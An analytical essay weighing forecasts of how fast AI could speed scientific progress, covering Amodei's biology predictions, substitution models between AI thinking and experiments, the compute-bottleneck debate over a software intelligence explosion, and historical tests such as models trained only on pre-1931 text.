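Amodei lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of complex systems, constraints from people, and physical laws. People impose limits through laws, habits and ethics, and he thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked. Physical laws are the firmest limit. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable. The list has no separate entry for a shortage of laboratories and technicians, which is odd because his forecast depends on running a great many experiments at once.

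Amodei expects AI researchers to get around most of these limits in time, but not physical laws. They would wait a lot at first, but later they might develop cell cultures that answer questions biologists now need live animals to study, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to run human trials with less bureaucracy. In the speed-up formula, *r*, the factor by which waiting time shrinks, would start near 1 and rise as they worked.

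His figure of fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years depends on his belief that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many come from small projects that nobody expected much from. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

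This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The same few people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and staff. Some of the 25 years were also spent gathering data. Researchers worked out only in 2005 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, by matching its sequences with viral DNA in databases that had grown enormously since the 1980s. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay replying to Amodei, argues that his forecast would need much faster experiments and better datasets. The essay covers only research on cells, not on animals or patients.

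Amodei also explains why he doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up. He is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, but open to a thousand years in five to ten, which would be at least as fast. These views are consistent because the limit he has in mind is a minimum time rather than a maximum speed. Researchers must go through several rounds of experiments and new instruments to learn things that nobody could deduce, and each round takes a while. A few years might be enough for those rounds and one year would not, but any number of projects could go through them at the same time. This works only if most discoveries don't depend on one another. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, but a thousand years of progress would presumably include some very long chains of discoveries that each depend on the last.

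He expects some results to take longer than ten years even with powerful AI, probably including copying a human mind into a computer. Biologists might double the human lifespan within ten years, but they might not yet know that they had succeeded.

### What he has said in 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, said that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. Soon afterwards, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared the arrival of powerful AI to a starting gun, because someone would still have to discover each cure, manufacture the drug and get it through the regulator. He expected robotics to follow perhaps a year or two later and its spread to be "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast". He also worried that AI would find drugs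 faster than the approval process could handle them.

*Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September Amodei repeated his forecast of five to ten years for most diseases, after Anthropic's AI, Claude, discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. His argument about biology relies on tools of this kind, although a single discovery is little evidence of how fast they will come. In November he told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. The end date has hardly moved since 2024, when he thought that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, which put the results between 2031 and 2036. But the new forecast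 assumes that powerful AI will arrive soon, whereas the 2024 forecast applied only if it arrived.

Doctors objected at once, and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, was among those who called the timeline impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Pharmaceutical executives said that AI cannot bypass development, trials and approval (Shrivastav, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*). Amodei never claimed that it could, but argued that very effective drugs would get through trials much faster. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit.

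*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, published by Asimov Press, makes a better objection to the idea that AI will make trials fast by designing better drugs. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, and to design better ones, an AI must first learn from rich data on people, especially from small early studies. So the AI would need trial results before it could design those drugs.

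### A 600-fold rise in research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider technology as a whole. They ask how much research effort, counted as the equivalent number of human researchers, would produce a century of progress in ten years. The answer is far more than ten times the usual amount, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. They use a standard model from economics:

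*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and *α* is a constant. The two exponents come from estimates for 1930 to 2015. When the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.25% a year.

Making *g* ten times larger requires *S* to be 21.5 times larger, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. That is enough only at the start. Once technology advances ten times faster, ideas also get harder to find ten times faster, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain the pace. Over ten years that is a further 29-fold rise, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620. This figure is low because ten years at that pace covers a century of normal progress, and growth of 4% a year over a century would multiply the number of researchers by 50, not 29. Using 50 gives about 1,100,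 close to the 1,000 that they use later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research effort AI could supply. In their conservative scenario, AI first does as much research as all human researchers combined, and its research effort then grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total. A later passage gives ten billion-fold for what seems to be the same scenario, but ten million-fold follows from their yearly rates, so it is the better figure. In the model, that growth would produce more than three hundred years of progress in a decade.

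The model so far treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. They expect people with so much cognitive labour to design experiments extremely carefully, build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots, which might build more robots and factories. The supply is still a thousand times larger than the higher requirement.

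The main text assumes the tenfold allowance, and a footnote gives some basis for it. The footnote treats thinking as 70% of what goes into research, which is roughly the share of research spending that pays for labour, and holds everything physical fixed. This gives an allowance of about twelve. But the footnote's formula also lets extra thinking make up for missing laboratories without limit, which people who think the physical world sets the pace deny. If thinking and laboratory work are strong complements, so that having more of one makes the other more needed, no fixed allowance is large enough.

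In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if AI researchers do the work that can run in parallel first, so that each further doubling of their effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. A ten million-fold rise in effort would then make technology advance about 13 times faster, and a ten billion-fold rise only about 18 times faster, even before ideas get harder to find. They concede that on this assumption a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly likely.

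They also argue that the slowest fields don't hold back the total, because overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, the world could get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. The arithmetic is right, but averaging this way makes the forecast much less informative about physical technology. If fields that produce half of all progress didn't speed up, the others would have to go 19 times as fast for the average speedup to be tenfold. Fast fields can also shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of American output, so further gains there hardly raise the average.

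### Whether AI stops near the human level

People who expect much faster progress object that Amodei in effect stops AI just above the human level, though his millions of copies could build far better successors within the five to ten years his forecast covers. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI would probably build more powerful AI, but that other limits would keep the effect smaller than people imagine. He told Patel in 2026 that the models could go on getting smarter, but that this might matter less and less once they had solved human biology. He is assuming that a much smarter AI couldn't shorten the waiting much further, which is the point in dispute.

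The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use partly supports the complaint. Three million copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed would do the work of 30 to 300 million people, which is 3 to 30 times the work of the world's roughly ten million researchers. In the model, a tenfold speed-up requires research effort to rise 21.5-fold on the first day and a further 29-fold over the decade. By that reckoning, Amodei's century of progress in a decade requires AI to keep improving, unless each copy is worth many ordinary researchers or most copies work on biology. All three men arrive at a century in a decade, but they do not really confirm one another because they start from very different amounts of research effort.

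### One technology at a time

Epoch AI wants forecasters to consider one named technology at a time and finds such averages of little use. Nobody could tell from a hundredfold rise in world output due to AI whether people had reached the stars or built molecular machines. It also asks forecasters for specific assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, what machinery they control and how much computing each one needs.

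Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by saying that forecasters can start with a billion AIs that only match the top human experts. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, the debate would at least narrow to which extra abilities would make it possible.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. In response, Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits it chose its examples to make the point. They also show a weakness in the method. Tsiolkovsky's calculation was right about what was possible, but it did not address how long the engines, pumps and guidance would take to develop. Epoch AI similarly says this kind of engineering study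 is better at showing a plausible route than at giving a date, yet the last step of its own proposal is to estimate the time.

Amodei expects cancer deaths and new cases to fall by perhaps 95% or more within five to ten years of powerful AI. He bases this partly on death rates, which have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Another hundred years at that rate would cut deaths by 87%, so his forecast amounts to somewhat more than a century of progress at that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no figure for cancer, but they name drug development among the fields that slow experiments will hold back. Their century of progress in a decade could happen without any new cancer drugs.

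Epoch AI has published no estimate for cancer either, but its method can be applied roughly by assuming that the AI needs no time to think. Amodei allows about a year to take a very effective drug from start to finish, and "a few tries" to get it right. Three tries in a row would then take three years, well within his forecast. But if doctors had to follow patients for five years to learn whether the cancer came back, three tries would take fifteen years. Testing many drugs at once could reduce the number of rounds. If each drug had an independent 10% chance of success, testing twenty would give an 88% chance that at least one works. But if all twenty depended on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they would probably fail together, and the researchers would have to start another five-year round.

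## How far extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments

The three views differ most over how well thinking can stand in for experiments that nobody has run. Economists have a formula for trade-offs of this kind, which they usually apply to workers and machines:

*Y* = [*a* × *L*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *K*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is cognitive labour and *K* is the number of experiments researchers can run. All three start at 1, so *L* = 100 means a hundred times as much thinking as now. The weight *a* is roughly the share of the research budget initially spent on thinking.

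The exponent *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so enough thinking could replace experiments entirely. As *r* approaches 0, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), and more thinking always helps, but by less and less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes this case for research as a whole. When *r* is below 0, the two inputs are complements. At *r* = −1 the formula is the same as the speed-up formula, with 1 − *a* as the share of time spent waiting.

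A negative *r* puts a ceiling on progress, because *L*^*r* shrinks toward zero as the amount of thinking, *L*, grows. If *K* stays at 1, *Y* approaches (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*). The table gives the speed-up when thinking and experiments start with equal weight (*a* = 0.5).

| *r* | 100 times more thinking | 100,000 times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 316 | no ceiling |
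| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal for the large increases in thinking on the right of the table, but hardly at all for small increases. Doubling thinking speeds up progress by 41% if *r* is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 33% if it is −1. It is therefore hard to tell these cases apart using records of ordinary research, in which the balance between thinkers and equipment shifts slowly.

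### Weak links

Economists explain a negative *r* by "weak links". A project consists of many tasks that must all be done well enough, so its output is limited by the step that is hardest to automate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses computers as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because computers do only part of the work.

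Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of income American businesses spent on computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so many more of them as prices fell that the share would have risen.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*), so a value below 1 means a negative *r*. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, or an *r* of about −2.3. With equal weights, that would limit the gain from unlimited thinking to a factor of about 1.35. But they took the figure from economy-wide studies of workers and machines, and the limit applies only while people keep doing the same tasks. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American productivity since 1950 would not have happened if machines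 had taken over no new tasks after that year. In their model, if AI continues past patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to research. He assumes that *r* is −1 and that a third of a research budget pays for machines and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of that third, because telescopes, centrifuges and buildings make up the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. How many tasks AI can do matters more in this model than how well it does them, so the gains become much larger once AI takes over work that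 people do now. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires automating about half.

These ceilings are higher than the basic formula gives because Jones lets laboratories spend savings from one task on others. If the machines' work, a third of the budget, became free and the rest of the budget stayed the same, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. Spending the saved third on the remaining tasks raises that to 2.25 times. By the same arithmetic, suppose AI did everything that people do in a laboratory, saving two thirds of the budget. Progress could then be at most 3 times as fast with the same equipment, or 9 times as fast if the laboratory spent the saved wages on more equipment at the same price.

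### Estimates of *r* in research

Jones takes his value of −1 from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found *r* below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they measured how results depend on the mix of people in a team. Their findings are evidence that strong researchers can't fully make up for weak colleagues, and only indirect evidence about whether they can make up for missing experiments.

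He also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. This shows that speeding up one task does little to speed up a whole field, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that speeds up all the thinking at once.

The most direct estimate comes from AI companies, where an experiment is usually a program running on chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute computing for staff will buy much more of it per employee. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means an *r* of about 0.6 and no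 ceiling.

They then counted experiments close in size to the companies' largest models, which had become more expensive as the models grew. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same dataset therefore supports both extremes, depending on what counts as an experiment.

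The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. That corresponds to an *r* of about −0.12, which again implies a ceiling, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an *r* of zero.

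Newer tests keep the supply of experiments fixed and vary who chooses and interprets them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight problems in AI research, each with a limit of 40 hours on one chip. The AI model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. For comparison, the researchers used the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, though the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 this saving has doubled about every three months. Results from the full 40 hours have improved much more slowly, with the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubling only every 14.6 months and no acceleration.

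*PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that plans its research before trying anything. Over six tasks it made 112 attempts, about 29% fewer than the 158 made by a comparable system with the same budget for running the AI, and its results were as good or better. Both results show that more thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed in a field where each test takes hours or less, but not whether a thousand times more thinking would keep reducing it.

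### The dispute over computing power

The debate about *r* is most developed for AI research itself. If AI systems could improve their own algorithms fast enough, each improvement would speed up the next, even with no new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Epoch AI made this objection using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies an *r* of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 6.

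Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the factory estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. When eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, their median answer was six times.

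Davidson also argues that *r* rises towards zero as firms reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Factories take years to do this, but he thinks fast AI systems might manage it in days or weeks. They could also get more experiments out of the same chips, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from tiny experiments or improving the training data, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

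He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because a vast number of clever researchers could shrink experiments, stop hopeless ones early and tune every piece of software. This is his judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. He puts *r* between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year on existing hardware.

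Davidson's ceilings assume equal weights, which is generous. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, that computing takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. With *a* at one third, an *r* of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6 instead of 32, so Davidson would have to accept a ceiling he finds implausible or move *r* closer to zero. Even an *r* of exactly 0 might not allow a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of how much AI software improves for each doubling of research effort were high enough for an explosion, but allowing for the weight of computing cut them by two thirds, which made them too low.

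Small experiments may also be a poor substitute for large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help the biggest models most also take the most computing to find and check.

The formula treats its two inputs alike, so it limits what extra computing can achieve, just as it limits what extra thinking can. The computing available for AI experiments grew very roughly 100 million-fold between 2012 and 2025. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and *r* was −0.4, all that computing could have made each researcher at most six times more productive, which is very hard to believe. The formula also implies that companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, and they haven't.

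Sceptics can avoid this strange answer by counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of counting chips. Those models have grown so fast that a company can probably run no more such experiments than it could ten years ago, which would mean *K* has hardly changed. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms should then have slowed over the decade, and it didn't. His reply is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have hidden the effect of a flat *K*.

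Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the tasks within AI research as weak links, with an elasticity of 0.61. An explosion still occurs in 49% of his simulations, because in those runs AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and its running costs fall quickly enough. His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the result doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the explosion.

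### Whether the replies apply to laboratories

Davidson's reply about reorganising is much weaker outside computing. A company can switch a chip from one experiment to another in seconds, but it can't use a DNA sequencer as a wind tunnel. A laboratory with a better plan still has to order equipment, wait for it and find people to run it. Even if *r* is close to zero in the long run, it could stay well below zero for years after thinking becomes abundant.

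His point about efficiency mostly fails too. A better algorithm lets every existing chip run more experiments at once, while a better theory of cancer doesn't let an incubator hold more cells. The theory may show that a laboratory needs fewer cells, but *r* already includes that saving.

His doubts about the factory estimates also apply to laboratories, since nobody has seen the amount of thinking grow a thousandfold in any field. Laboratories have an advantage, though, because they can buy more equipment with the money they save on thinking, whereas the dispute about AI research is over a fixed number of chips. Another advantage is that wages take about 70% of ordinary research spending, so *a* may be nearer 0.7, although some of those wages pay for manual work. With *a* at 0.7, an *r* of −0.5 would give a ceiling of 11 instead of 4.

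The formula also leaves out time, since *K* is the same whether a hundred experiments run one after another or all at once. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that sequential and parallel experiments aren't interchangeable even on chips. In a laboratory the difference is greater, and a low *r* may partly reflect long sequences of tests rather than a shortage of equipment.

### Measuring *r*

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much the budget affects what they discover. Measuring *r* would also require varying the amount of thinking, for example by giving some teams far more AI help than others.

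With equal weights and an *r* of 0, a hundredfold increase in thinking would make progress 10 times faster whatever the budget for experiments. With an *r* of −1, it would make progress only twice as fast when experiments are scarce, but about 50 times as fast when they are a hundred times more plentiful. The organisers would need increases of about this size to tell the two cases apart, because twofold changes would give almost the same results in both.

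AI research already has most of the tools for such an experiment. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that do research, the organisers set a total budget, count every operation against it, and can change its size while keeping everything else the same. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests keep the budget fixed and change the thinker, so combining the two designs would vary both. Only a few companies could afford to repeat the experiment at the scale of the largest models.

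A funder could randomly assign both instrument time and AI help to laboratory teams working on the same problem, such as finding a molecule that binds to a given protein. The trial would have to last a year or more to give teams time to buy equipment and rearrange their work. A trial of a few weeks would measure only the short-run value of *r*, which is probably lower.

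## What can be learned from observations already made

Mathematics has always been done without new observations, so it is one test of how far thinking can replace experiments, and AI sped it up enormously in 2026. The historian Mark Humphries (2026) describes that autumn's results in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Days later Anthropic posted a solution to VP versus VNP, a problem about which formulas are hard to compute. The proof checker Lean can verify the Riemann proof, although human experts don't yet understand it.

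None of this took any laboratory time, but it settles less about the physical world than the names suggest. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Real water can't reach an infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it at some point in such a flow. Physicists already expected this, because the equations treat water as continuous when it is made of molecules. Finding out where the equations fail requires measurements of real water.

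AI has also become good at working out what known physical laws imply. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, and found real physics errors in only 12. After the researchers corrected the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. But these tests ask for the consequences of accepted theories, which is a different task from finding out which theory is true.

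### The falling apple

In his parable about the flickering stars, Yudkowsky claimed that a perfect reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The reasoner might rank the theory below Newton's law, in which masses attract one another, but would be taking it seriously.

In a long rebuttal, a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that a few frames would teach a powerful AI a lot, such as that objects exist, have three dimensions and can speed up. But the gains then shrink quickly. Three frames give a single measurement of the apple's acceleration, a few dozen would show that it is constant, and after 2,000, another frame adds practically nothing.

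The video also contains no sign that masses attract one another. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of

*F* = *G* × *m*² / *d*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal left out this division, so the essay's figure is more than ten times too small. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, not a tenth of a nanometre, and two apples alone in empty space would collide after about 30 hours, not five days.

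Yudkowsky's argument still fails after the correction. If the picture is a metre wide and has 1,920 columns of pixels, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, which is 400,000 times the distance the apple moved. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the other apple's gravitational pull. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

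Many other explanations fit the video equally well. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The video might even be artificial. titotal illustrated the essay with images of an apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

Probability theory shows which part of Yudkowsky's claim survives. After seeing the frames, a perfect reasoner's odds on Einstein against Newton are:

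odds after = odds before × (probability of these frames if Einstein is right) / (probability of these frames if Newton is right)

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the fraction equals 1 and the frames leave the odds unchanged. If general relativity is on the reasoner's list, it got there through mathematics. This is quite plausible, since Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry almost sixty years before Einstein needed it, and a reasoner that had explored all of mathematics could have written down Einstein's equations.

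It is harder to say how high general relativity would rank. Newton's law takes fewer symbols, but Einstein's equations are also short for someone fluent in curved geometry, and they look natural to anyone who knows that nothing travels faster than light. Physicists learned that from experiments with light and electricity, which the video doesn't show. A theory somewhere on a list of a million candidates is of little use until an observation moves it up. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames themselves would make general relativity fairly likely, and the rebuttal succeeds against that reading.

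### What Einstein had to work with

The accelerating spaceship also matters because general relativity grew out of the same idea. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in a closed box couldn't tell steady acceleration from gravity. That is true only if everything falls equally fast, whatever its weight or material. A webcam could check this to within perhaps a few per cent. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how Einstein made the discovery, traces the actual evidence from Newton's pendulums, accurate to one part in a thousand, to Loránd Eötvös's experiments, accurate to about one in a billion.

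Einstein also had his 1905 theory of special relativity, which covers observers moving at constant speed. It explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz explained the same failure by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through the ether. Both theories predicted that the experiment would find nothing, so repeating it could not have decided between them. Physicists eventually settled the question by reasoning, preferring Einstein's account because it did not need an ether.

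Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that the pull of the other planets didn't account for all of the turning. He, too, made his discovery from old data, using records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun that went back to 1697. He put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds a century, the figure titotal repeats. Simon Newcomb later corrected it to 43, about a hundredth of a degree. Some astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan.

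Einstein didn't start from Mercury, as Zahavy and *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) both stress, but Mercury later helped him reject a wrong theory. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. The theory they published instead explained only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which was one of Einstein's reasons for abandoning it in 1915. On 18 November his new equations gave the full 43, and a week later he had them in their final form.

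Einstein had therefore spent eight years almost entirely on thinking, using measurements that other people had already made. But general relativity also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what he had calculated in 1911, and astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse. Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer in Berlin, had already tried to measure the bending on old eclipse photographs that the Lick Observatory in California had taken while searching for Vulcan, but they weren't good enough. He travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him.

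In 1919 British astronomers photographed an eclipse from Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, to measure how much the Sun bends starlight. Their best instrument in Brazil gave 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, and the one on Príncipe gave 1.61 ± 0.30. Another instrument in Brazil gave about 0.93, but the astronomers discounted it because the heat had apparently spoiled its focus.

Einstein's work on general relativity and its testing took twelve years, from 1907 to 1919, and the last four came after he had finished the thinking. By the speed-up formula, even infinitely fast thinking would have made the project at most three times as fast. But anyone convinced by the theory's match with Mercury's orbit could have accepted it as soon as the thinking was done.

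### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed using this history as a test by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes several attempts at such "historical" models.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift and descriptions of some of the observations behind quantum theory and relativity, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. In one answer, the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect. It did not develop the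 idea, and most of its answers only imitated the physics prose of the period. *GPT-1905*, a similar model with a slightly later cutoff, learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), very few by current standards.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie-1930, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The model can't take Hassabis's test because its training text includes relativity, so the researchers measured its foresight in other ways. They calculated how improbable it rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated events after 1930 as more improbable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off.

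They also showed the model a few programs in Python, a computer language that didn't exist until decades later, and asked it to write new ones. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, it solved only very simple ones. In its best answer, it took a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and turned it into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Such a test is hard to run cleanly. Talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from later text that slipped through the filter. This can happen when an archive misdates a document or an editor adds a modern introduction. Scanned books also contain many misread letters. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on raw scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human-transcribed text.

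The shortage of old text is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 are far stronger, so a historical model's failure is very weak evidence about what those systems could have done with the knowledge of 1911.

In May 2026 five researchers proposed a stricter procedure, the Einstein Test. Developers first hand over the details of their AI. A committee then picks a past breakthrough and gives the AI everything people knew beforehand, along with the problem scientists faced, worded so as not to hint at the answer. The AI can ask a team of experts for the result of any experiment that was possible at the time, or design its own experiment, which the team must arrange to have done. To pass, the AI has to produce a theory equivalent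 to or better than the historical one. Because the procedure tests thinking together with experiments, it is more useful for judging how fast science could advance. Counting the AI's requests would show how few observations a good thinker needs.

### Whether such a model could propose a new principle

Zahavy thinks current language models would fail to discover general relativity mainly because of how they reason, not because of their size. They are good at induction, which means finding a rule that fits many examples, and at deduction, which means working out what a rule implies, but Einstein needed abduction, which means inventing an explanation for a puzzling fact. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost none in Newton's theory, and it might well have fixed the error in Mercury's orbit by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Einstein found the equivalence principle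 by imagining how it would feel to fall, and Zahavy argues that a machine would need a simulated world to act in before it could do the same. He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues (2025) gives this some support. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity and found that it had learned a different, incorrect law for each set of planets. But that model only predicted orbits. A system that can write down an equation and check it against all the planets at once might do much better.

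Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 without imagining any bodily experience. In their account, Planck acted because classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. They still doubt that current models could do what Planck did, because a language model faces no penalty for holding on to a wrong theory. But their example of pure thought began with new measurements, which their history leaves out. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens told Planck that new readings of long-wavelength heat radiation didn't fit the accepted formula. Planck found a better formula that evening and, over the following weeks, introduced the quantum to explain it.

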